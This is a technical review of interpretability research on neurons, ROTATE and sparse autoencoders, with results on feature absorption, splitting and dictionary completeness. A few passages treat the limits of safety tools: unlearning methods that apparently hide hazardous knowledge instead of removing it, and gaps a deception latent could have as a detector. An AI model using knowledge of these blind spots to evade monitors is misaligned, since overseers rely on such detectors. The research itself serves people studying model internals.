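- In the simulation test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token. For strong activations, putting the predictions in place of the real values repaired 73% of the damage that ablating the neuron had caused, as a share of the most that any repair could achieve.
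- In the writing test, the descriptions were good enough to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest of the three tests. The description "American states" would separate passages about Colorado from random text almost perfectly, although it would be wrong about Utah. Simulation is harder because the prediction has to be good enough for the rest of the network to use. The writing test shows that a description captures a pattern beyond the passages the agents had seen, but it can't reveal a mode they missed.

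### How readable neurons can store a distributed fact

Most of this work starts from what makes a neuron fire. Since a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector w, Shone and Dunlap instead asked how w affects the model's output. They described this effect in words using the J-lens, a method for finding the words that a direction makes a model ready to output.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows the difference between what a neuron detects and what it adds. It fires on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic as a detector, but in both cases it adds the word "John". An automatic description of when the neuron fires did not mention John. When the neuron is active with its gate open, its activation is always negative, so it adds a multiple of −w, and anyone who read w with the wrong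 sign would also have missed the name.

A single output vector could still combine several concepts, so Shone and Dunlap sampled cases and checked whether a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. It did in at most about 1% of cases. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which addresses the concern that each layer uses its own coordinates.

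Their third finding is that although a model usually gets a fact wrong only after changes to many neurons, those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the score for "Austin", and the next best answer has a score of 6. Removing three neurons still leaves "Austin" ahead by 7 to 6, and the model gets the answer wrong only after losing at least five. No single neuron contains the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, but each can still have a clear meaning, such as "Texas" or "say a capital".

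Each activation here means something on its own, unlike in the earlier French and law example, where an activation of 7 meant little until combined with the other neuron's value. The fact is distributed only in the sense that many neurons contribute to it, so evidence that many neurons are involved doesn't show that they are unreadable. Explaining the fact also requires describing how the neurons combine, so a list of readable neurons isn't enough.

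In a companion study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether readable neurons are useful. An AI agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons according to what made them fire and what they added. These neurons were generally better at spotting harmful text than keyword or similarity searches, but classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still. The neurons worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors. Neurons also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods in the study, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, appeared to hide it instead of removing it.

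### How many neurons a prediction needs

The figure of 92.2% came from one model. A group writing as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They fixed the allowed rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. The table gives their results for dense models, which have no router and use every neuron on every token:

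| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons, while the largest needed only 21.5%. The number needed still rose, because the total grew from about 37,000 to about 1.3 million. Part of this rise may come from the way the test works, because larger models start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% increase allows them less additional error in absolute terms.

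These numbers may be compatible with circuits of 200 neurons, because the two experiments measured different things. Arora and colleagues explained one choice between two verbs and fixed the remaining neurons at their average values, while inneratom-ai tested predictions over a whole vocabulary and set the remaining neurons to zero. A model may need very few neurons for any one distinction but a great many to predict ordinary text well.

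The experiment didn't examine what any neuron means, so despite the post's title, its result doesn't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job. The group plans to study neurons' meanings separately. The result does affect how much readable neurons would help explain a model's predictions. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect description, a nearly complete account of one prediction would involve 286,000 of them.

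The group also questioned the 7.8% figure for the Qwen model, because Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert untouched. With that expert's neurons included, their rule kept about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed about 12% of them to stay within the same limit, which is still sparse but noticeably less so than 7.8%.

Routing can also make neurons look more selective than they are, because a neuron inside an expert only receives the tokens that the router sends there. If a router sent one expert nothing but computer code, every neuron in that expert would look like a code neuron, even one that would respond to any text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group concluded that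 much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from the sorting of tokens. It has not run this check on the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the same explanation may not apply there.

### Which texts the researcher looks at

A neuron also looks simpler if the test data leave out some of what makes it fire. On a set of pictures without cars, the InceptionV1 neuron for cats and cars would seem to detect only cats. The blogger testingthewaters raised this objection to the Goodfire studies in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026). Researchers want to interpret models partly to predict their behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where descriptions that hold on ordinary text may fail.

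The post suggests testing text with patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to make models behave oddly, system prompts and other texts that get special emphasis in training, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. As earlier support for the objection, Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which found that explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. A rate such as 95% applies only to texts like those in the test, though none of this shows that the 2026 descriptions fail on unusual text.

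### Splitting one neuron's weights

An analysis can depend less on a dataset if it starts from the neuron's weights, which are the same whatever text the model reads. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method that splits a weight vector into parts without running the model on any text.

It begins by multiplying the vector by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the vector stands for one clear concept, a few related tokens should get very high scores and the rest should be close to average. Kurtosis measures this. For scores z with mean μ and standard deviation s, it is

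K = average of ((z − μ) / s)⁴

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If 10 tokens out of 100,000 scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the kurtosis of the scores would be about 10,000. Avrahamy and colleagues checked whether kurtosis is high for neurons that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept. They tested two models. The median neuron of this kind had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in one model and 95% in the other.

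For a neuron with weight vector w, ROTATE searches for another vector v of the same length that minimises

−λ log(1 + K(v)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term rewards a sharp peak in the token scores. The rest penalises v for pointing away from w, since otherwise the search could settle on a sharply peaked direction unrelated to the neuron. The constant λ balances the two. The resulting v is a "vocabulary channel". ROTATE then hides the tokens that contributed most to the peak and searches again, so it finds a different channel each time. Avrahamy and colleagues repeated this 50 times for each weight vector.

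They tried it on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B. On the input side, they split the gate vector g into channels. For each text that strongly activated a neuron, they removed the best-matching channel from g. The neuron's activation fell to nearly zero on those texts and hardly changed on texts that matched other channels. The fall is partly a result of choosing the channel for its match with the text. The lack of change on the other texts is more informative, since it suggests that the channels control separate parts of the neuron's behaviour.

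Descriptions of the channels did less well. In the main test, a language model wrote some texts that fit a channel's description and others that didn't. A channel passed if the first set activated the neuron more strongly. Between 46 and 71% of channels passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 33 to 49% for parts taken from sparse autoencoders and 17 to 25% for random ones. ROTATE was clearly the best of these methods, but in both Gemma layers more than half of its channels failed.

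Combining the channels into one description of the whole neuron worked better. On texts that activated a neuron moderately (ranked 100th to 500th), a judge model preferred ROTATE's combined descriptions in 63 to 69% of comparisons with those from a strong method based on the most activating texts. On the strongest activations, ROTATE did about as well as another method, which combined activating texts with token scores. This fits the objection about datasets, that descriptions based on a neuron's top examples tend to miss what it does the rest of the time.

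On the output side, when the researchers removed a channel from w and had the model put the vector into words, that channel's tokens appeared 87 to 90% less often. Unlike input channels, which respond to different texts, all the output channels act whenever the neuron fires. This seems to conflict with Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. But ROTATE returns 50 channels because the researchers asked for 50, so the count is weak evidence of how many concepts a neuron has. Many of the channels may be related to each other or too weak to matter. A direct comparison on the same neurons would help settle this.

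The model doesn't make this split when it runs. Suppose a gate vector g is the sum of two channels, p and q. The neuron computes g · x = p · x + q · x, and only the total affects its activation. A text that scores 3 on p and 0 on q opens the gate as far as one that scores 0 on p and 3 on q. If u · x is also the same for both, the neuron adds the same vector to the stream. Later layers can distinguish the two texts only by using other information in the stream, just as they need information from other neurons to distinguish "John" the program from "John" the evangelist.

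## How does a sparse autoencoder split an activation into parts?

A sparse autoencoder takes apart activations, whereas ROTATE takes apart a neuron's weights. The autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few latents, which are the entries of its dictionary. Researchers train it on millions or billions of activations while keeping the model's own weights fixed, and they hope each latent will match one feature.

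The encoder turns an activation x into one number per latent:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

The decoder multiplies each latent's direction dᵢ by its number fᵢ and adds up the results:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Row i of the matrix E determines which activations switch latent i on, and dᵢ is what the latent adds to the copy. As in the toy model of superposition, a negative entry in b removes weak interference from other features. The vector c is the same for every input. The autoencoder usually has several times as many latents as x has entries, so the dictionary has room for features in superposition.

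Training minimises this loss:

|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the copy. It isn't enough on its own, because a dictionary with one latent for each neuron's positive values and another for its negative values would copy every activation perfectly and reveal nothing new. The second term, the L1 penalty, adds up the latents' activations, so training favours dictionaries that need little total activation and leave most latents at zero. The constant λ balances the two terms. Training also keeps every dᵢ at length 1, because otherwise doubling the length of dᵢ and halving fᵢ would halve that latent's penalty without changing the copy. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the same encoder and decoder, with one loss term for error and one for sparsity.

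### Why a compound can cost less than its parts

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three latents: "red" with direction (1, 0), "triangle" with direction (0, 1) and "red triangle" with direction (0.6, 0.8). On an input with a red triangle, the activation is (0.6, 0.8). Two combinations of latents copy it exactly:

| Latents used | Sum | Squared error | L1 cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
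| "red" and "triangle" | 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) | 0 | 1.4 |
| "red triangle" | 1 × (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1 |

Because every direction has length 1, the L1 penalty equals the length of the path from the origin to the activation. A straight line is shorter than a path along the two axes, so the penalty is lower for one compound direction than for its two parts.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "red triangle" latent that replaces "red" and "triangle" when the two often occur together. A sparse autoencoder can learn such a latent even if the model represents colour and shape as separate features and its later layers use them separately, because the loss depends only on the activations and not on what the model does with them.

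*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) reported such compounds in toy data made of colour and shape pairs. In the comments, a reader argued that the intended features were not the true features of the first dataset, and the author who replied agreed that the autoencoder hadn't really learned compounds there. It is also unclear how common compounds are in large models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a large release of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, lists this among the open problems.

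There is also pressure in the other direction, because a compound is a poor substitute for a part that appears alone. A triangle that isn't red has the activation (0, 1). Latents can't be negative, so building this from "red triangle" requires another latent that takes the red away, with direction (−1, 0):

1.25 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.75 × (−1, 0) = (0, 1)

This has a sparsity penalty of 2, while a "triangle" latent would have a penalty of 1. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the same point with a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they would also need the word "nosidewalk".

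The more often two features occur apart, the more a small dictionary gains from having a latent for each. A large dictionary can have latents for "red", "triangle" and "red triangle", but the L1 penalty will still favour "red triangle" whenever both features are present. According to *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, lowering the penalty's weight, λ, reduces the pressure to form compounds but may also let unrelated features share a latent, and there may be no value that avoids both problems.

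### What the other designs change

A TopK autoencoder drops the sparsity penalty, keeps the K largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each latent its own threshold and leaves values above it unchanged. Its penalty usually depends on how many latents are active rather than how strongly they activate.

One reason for these designs is that the L1 penalty makes latent values too small. If an activation has length 1 and lies exactly along one latent's direction, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, where f is the latent's value and λ is the penalty's weight. This loss is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the latent has a value of 0.9 instead of 1. Designs that don't penalize large latent values avoid this error.

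They also choose differently between descriptions. With K = 2, a TopK autoencoder has no preference between "red triangle" and its two parts. This removes the bias towards the compound on that input, but it can leave the answer undetermined. For example, (1, 0) is one unit of a latent along that direction, but it is also

0.83 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.83 × (0.6, −0.8)

where the second entries cancel. The L1 penalty charges 1 for the single latent and 1.67 for the pair. TopK allows either at no extra cost.

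Two sparse autoencoders can reconstruct activations equally well while dividing them into different parts. Delisle and Tan (2026) found this effect in language models, as reported in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. One direction in the residual stream often accounts for most of the variation in the activations. Their TopK autoencoders rebuilt this direction from 38 to 106 partly aligned latents, which differed from one training run to the next. When they added an L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important latents that had a match in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the reconstruction error and the number of active latents barely changed.

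The features a TopK autoencoder learns also depend on the choice of K. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes a toy model in which 11 features were active on average. An autoencoder that used 11 latents per input learned the true features exactly. With only 5, every latent mixed in parts of other features that often occurred with its own. With 18, some latents were wrong but many were correct. In a smaller toy model, using an average of 1.8 latents when the true number was 2 was enough to cause mixing. Nobody knows the right number for a language model, but these results suggest that allowing too many active latents is safer than allowing too few.

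Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to reproduce the layer's output, so its latents describe what the layer does rather than what a vector contains. A skip transcoder adds a matrix that maps the input directly to the output. If part of what the layer does is pass on "French" at half strength, the matrix can do that, so the latents only have to describe the non-linear part. McDougall and colleagues found that this matrix reduced the error at a given level of sparsity.

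### The first results on language models

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) popularized the method in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and examined one with 4,096 latents in detail. Its latents were much easier to interpret than the neurons, whose median score was 0 in the same rating. Cunningham and colleagues had independently investigated the same approach.

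Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models without superposition, so that they would not need to take activations apart. This got rid of superposition but not of polysemantic neurons. They explain why with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model predicts that token perfectly and splits its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training on prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition.

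Researchers chose the sparse autoencoder partly because it is a fairly weak method. Finding the sparsest exact description of an activation is computationally very hard, and no network does it in one step. A strong search algorithm might therefore recover features that the model itself cannot read. An autoencoder's encoder is a set of weighted sums followed by a ReLU, much like an MLP layer, so a layer of the model could probably read whatever the encoder reads.

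This suggests that one layer of a model is powerful enough to compute a latent from the model's own activations, but not that any layer does so. The encoder's weights belong to the second network, and the model never receives the list f. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description.

### When does the method recover the true features?

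Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, solved a simplified case exactly. They assumed that the true features overlap in opposite pairs or polygons, as in the toy models of superposition, and left out the biases and the L1 penalty. In this case, one best solution gives each latent the direction of a true feature. The strengths of the latents can still be wrong in two ways.

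Cui and colleagues call one of these problems feature shrinking. Suppose one feature has its own dimension and two others point in opposite directions along a second dimension. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the opposite pair nearly cancels, and the latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature is the strongest, but its latent is smaller than the first feature's. No decoder could have avoided this, because the activation would have been the same if the second feature had strength 0.2 and the third were absent.

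In feature vanishing, latents disappear although their features are present. Take three features 120° apart in a plane, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Each readout is the feature's own strength minus half of each of the other two:

| Feature | True strength | Readout | Latent after ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.35 − 0.15 = 0 | 0 |
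| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.35 − 0.25 = −0.3 | 0 |

Part of this loss was again unavoidable, because the three directions cancel when their strengths are equal. The strengths 0.4, 0.2 and 0 therefore produce the same activation. A more powerful decoder could still have found those two features, but the autoencoder found only one. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises the same concern more generally. Sparse recovery has a unique answer only under certain conditions, such as low overlap between the directions, and a nearly linear encoder may be too weak to find that answer even when the dictionary is known.

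Cui and colleagues prove that recovery becomes exact as features become so rare that an input almost never has more than one. Real text surely has more than one feature at a time, but their examples use two dimensions, where feature directions overlap a lot, and interference should be much milder in a layer with thousands of dimensions. The result gives more reason to doubt the strengths of latents than their directions.

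Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about directions. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K "atomic" features from a fixed set, and that these features occur in enough different combinations and have directions that don't overlap too much. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer features per input, and that a dictionary with fewer entries would need at least 2K of them for some inputs. They also prove that a dictionary too small to hold every feature should still recover the most common ones, as long as K is well chosen and any two features sometimes occur apart.

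One testable prediction is that the features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Researchers tested this by training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a close match in all five larger sizes. Larger dictionaries sometimes separated concepts that a smaller one had combined. For example, one latent responded to both mathematical transformations and the *Transformers* franchise, and the largest dictionary had separate latents for these.

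The 70% figure is good evidence that dictionaries aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that the directions they share are the true parts, because the same training objective could lead every dictionary to the same combinations of parts. Other studies have found latents that split into narrower ones, don't activate on some inputs where they should, or don't reappear in other dictionaries.

### What shape a feature needs to have

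Most theory about recovering features assumes that each feature is a direction. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that every autoencoder design makes further assumptions about how a model arranges its features, and that a design can miss features that don't fit its assumptions.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when a weighted sum of the activation's entries passes a threshold, so the activations that turn it on all lie on one side of a flat boundary. It can match a feature only if such a boundary separates the activations with the feature from those without it. Suppose a model represented low, medium and high urgency as lengths 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. A latent could be active for high urgency alone, or for medium and high together, but not for medium alone.

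A TopK autoencoder keeps only the K latents with the highest scores, so whether a latent is active depends on the scores of the others. If the biases are zero, making an activation ten times longer multiplies every score by ten, and the same K latents stay active. The design therefore separates features by angle. It also uses the same number of latents on every input, which suits features that all have the same number of dimensions. That condition fails in a model that represents some features as single directions and the days of the week as a circle, which spans two dimensions.

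Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on toy data and real activations, and the standard designs did miss features that didn't fit their assumptions. A new design called SpaDE, which allows for both curved boundaries and features with different numbers of dimensions, found some of the features the standard designs missed. When a dictionary has no latent for a concept, the model may still represent that concept in a form the autoencoder can't isolate.

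An autoencoder can also represent a feature misleadingly by splitting it across many latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that when autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents were trained on points around a circle, each latent covered one arc. Someone who counted latents would find up to 24 features, although the data had one two-dimensional feature. If covering the circle more finely keeps reducing the error, an autoencoder may also use latents for the circle that could have represented rarer features.

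### Do people find dictionary entries easier to understand?

A single person made the 2023 ratings. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger comparison, which recruited 481 people and used two older image networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. Its dictionaries came from non-negative matrix factorisation, a related method that also represents activations as sums of dictionary entries but allows no negative numbers in the entries or their strengths.

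Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a dictionary entry, and nine that didn't, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the first experiment, people could sometimes choose correctly by noticing that one group showed monkeys and the other didn't, without understanding what the neuron or entry detected. The other two experiments therefore tried to match what the images in the two groups showed.

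| Network and comparison images | Correct with dictionary entries | Correct with neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50, any subject | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| ResNet50, similar subjects | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG16, similar subjects | 81.5% | 77.1% |

Dictionary entries did better than neurons every time, and their results improved in deeper layers. The entries also affected the networks' decisions at least as much as the neurons did, so the patterns people found easier to recognise were ones the networks used.

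The advantage was only 4 to 9 percentage points, though, and people did well with neurons too. The selection method may have favored the dictionaries. For each neuron, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten dictionary entries from the layer's activations on those images, and used the entry that was most often the strongest. That entry probably described a narrower group of images than the neuron did. The experiments also tested only the strongest activations. They support using dictionaries for image networks of this kind, but don't settle the comparison for modern language models, where neurons can give equally sparse circuits.

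### Readable latents from random networks

If an autoencoder reveals what a model has learned, it should give much worse results on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. In another, they kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest. They also tested the models as they were before training.

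For each autoencoder, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents from texts that activated them. A language model then used each description to judge whether marked tokens had activated the latent. In many settings, especially with the larger models, random networks scored close to trained ones. Their scores fell to about chance only when Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared.

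A sparse autoencoder can find a "Paris" latent even in a network with random weights, probably because of structure in the text. The word "Paris" enters the network as the same vector every time, and any one word is rare. If an activation is x = Dz, where z lists the features, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves the same few features active. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random layers only preserve this sparse structure or also strengthen it.

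In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens than those in earlier layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. In the random models, most latents responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

The experiment shows that a high average score for descriptions isn't evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned, because the structure of language can produce the same score. Heap and colleagues note that this doesn't show that latents from trained models are meaningless. It also doesn't weaken the evidence from steering. The effect of the Golden Gate Bridge direction, for example, depended on what later layers had learned to do with it, and a random network can't produce sensible text to steer.

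### What the copy leaves out

The decoder's copy is never exact. Researchers usually report the share of variance it explains, which is 1 minus the ratio of its squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average activation. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists 75% for a dictionary of 16,384 latents that Google released for the middle of Gemma 2 2B.

Another test replaces the real activations with the copies and runs the rest of the model. For the Gemma dictionary, this raised the loss from 2.94 to 3.05, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 10% on average. Neuronpedia lists this as a score of 0.99 out of 1. The score looks so high because the baseline is deleting the layer's vector altogether, which raises the loss to 12.44.

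The share of variance explained can also make an autoencoder look better than it is. Some tokens, often the first in a text, produce enormous values in a few coordinates of the residual stream, and these can put almost all the variance along one direction. An autoencoder that reconstructs this direction well will score highly even if it reconstructs everything else poorly. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but about 99.89% of the variance lay along one direction. The dictionaries missed 33% of the remaining variance, which was only 0.04% of the total.

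Across the models tested, the study's standard dictionaries missed between 12 and 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards cut this error by about a third for Qwen2.5-7B, but by less than 5% for the other models. These dictionaries were fairly small, with 64 active latents per token, so larger ones may do better. For released dictionaries, the overall error can understate the error outside the dominant direction. The two were nearly equal for the older Gemma Scope release, which includes the Gemma 2 dictionary above, but for Gemma Scope 2 the error outside the dominant direction was typically about twice the overall figure.

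Some of what the dictionaries miss has a regular structure. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 result by Engels and colleagues that a linear function of the original activation can predict much of the error.

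## Are the recovered parts the basic ones?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no alternative is equally good), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides further). Many researchers hoped that a large enough sparse autoencoder would find such a set. The evidence so far is mostly against this, though some of the failures come from the training objective and others seem to come from how networks store certain concepts.

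### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model whose dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger dictionary for the same model had three base64 latents, which responded to letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. When a larger dictionary divides one latent into several like this, it is called feature splitting.

Splitting can be harmless. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with separate, easily recognised latents for tokens that start with "L" and with "l". Splitting becomes a problem when the general latent disappears. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a "punctuation" latent that splits into "comma", "period" and "question mark". Each new latent must then add the punctuation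 direction as well as its own, so the general concept is still encoded but no single latent represents it.

Peng and colleagues predict that general latents lost this way should return once a dictionary has room for both levels. They tested this on their two embedding models with hierarchies of prefixes, places and species. Recovery at every level was best in one of the two largest dictionaries (65,536 and 131,072 latents). Some general latents disappeared at medium sizes and then came back, so a latent that splits between two dictionary sizes is weak evidence that there is no bottom level.

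### When a general latent goes silent

Chanin and colleagues looked for a subtler failure by testing a property with a known right answer, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that asked for a word's first letter, and trained a linear probe (a weighted sum fitted to labelled examples) to read the letter from the residual stream at that word. They then checked whether any single latent could replace the probe.

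One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on "short", even though the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A different latent, which responded to variants of "short", activated instead. Its direction had about a fifth of the main latent's similarity to the probe, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" feature.

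Ablating the "short" latent had a far larger effect on the model's preference for S than ablating any other latent. The effect was no longer significant when Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction before ablating it. They call this feature absorption, in which a specific latent performs part of a general latent's function and the general latent does not activate in those cases.

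The sparsity penalty causes this, just as it can produce a "red triangle" latent. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and everything else about "short" has the direction (0, 1), so that "short" produces the activation (1, 1). One merged latent in that direction incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones. Triangles are sometimes not red, but "short" always starts with S, so the merged latent works every time the word appears. The general "starts with S" latent remains because it is still used to represent other words.

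Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four perpendicular features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only with another, the autoencoder merged that pair and still recovered the other two. Absorption can therefore come from the training objective alone. In Gemma, too, the gap is in the dictionary and not the network, since the probe could detect the letter from the network's activations on "short".

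Absorption occurred in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of released ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it only counts cases where the main latents don't activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates. A latent for deception could have similar gaps, and someone using it as a detector wouldn't know which cases it missed.

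Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for almost the reverse, where a general latent replaces the specific ones. Suppose k related concepts are active together, and each adds a shared direction plus a part of its own with length α, perpendicular to the rest. If every active latent costs λ, then k specific latents cost λk and copy the activation exactly. One general latent costs only λ but misses the individual parts, which adds an error of α²k. The general latent is cheaper when

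λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With two active concepts and α² = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2. Trained autoencoders switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 toy settings. The level of a hierarchy that a dictionary recovers therefore depends partly on the penalty for using a latent, which the researcher sets.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues tried to remove absorption by changing the objective. Their Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries inside one another. If x̂ₘ is the copy made with only the first m latents, training minimises the sum of the errors at every size:

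Σₘ |x − x̂ₘ|²

They used five dictionary sizes, from 2,048 to 65,536 latents. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short". It has to reconstruct "short", represented as (1, 1), using only the direction (1, 0). The squared error is 2 if the latent doesn't fire and 1 if it fires at strength 1, so the latent learns to fire. In the larger dictionaries that latent is already active, and the "short" latent only has to add (0, 1).

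The table compares dictionaries of 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active per token:

| Measure | Standard dictionary | Matryoshka dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. The network was the same in both cases, so the difference in absorption is strong evidence that most of the absorption came from the method. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that such problems are "not fundamental limitations" of sparse autoencoders.

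A dictionary without these gaps could still have the wrong parts. Researchers choose the nested sizes, and the early latents are those most useful for reconstructing the model's activations. These latents may not match the model's own general concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* also warns that this training doesn't guarantee the same features across runs or levels of sparsity.

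### Adding latents and dividing them

Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries are complete by moving latents between them, a method they call stitching. They added latents from a 1,536-entry dictionary for GPT-2 small to a 768-entry one, one at a time. If the reconstruction error fell, the latent had supplied something the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it rose, the dictionary was now representing the same thing twice.

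Adding a latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one tended to reduce the error if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with everything already there. There were 657 such latents, including one for the phrase "make sure". Leask and colleagues added these and swapped the others in for similar latents in the smaller dictionary. This converted each dictionary into the next size up, as far as 12,288 entries, and the error fell on average at each stage.

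This shows that the small dictionaries were incomplete, but not that every dictionary must be. Peng and colleagues' theory, in which a small dictionary holds only the most common features, predicts the same result.

Some of the swapped latents each resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggested that they were compounds. To split them, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder. The second autoencoder expressed each direction as a sum of about four entries from a new dictionary of 2,304 "meta-latents".

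The latent for Albert Einstein divided into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system divided into those for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. In a broader test, GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and tried to pick that latent out of five. It succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

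The large dictionary's latents are therefore often not atomic. But the meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so a large part of the "Einstein" latent may be specific to Einstein. The capital E part also looks like a result of absorption, because a latent that has absorbed "starts with E" will contain that direction. GPT-2 does seem to represent Einstein near scientists and German things, but the experiment didn't test whether later layers use those parts separately. A separate network, trained on the dictionary's weights, divided the latents entirely outside GPT-2.

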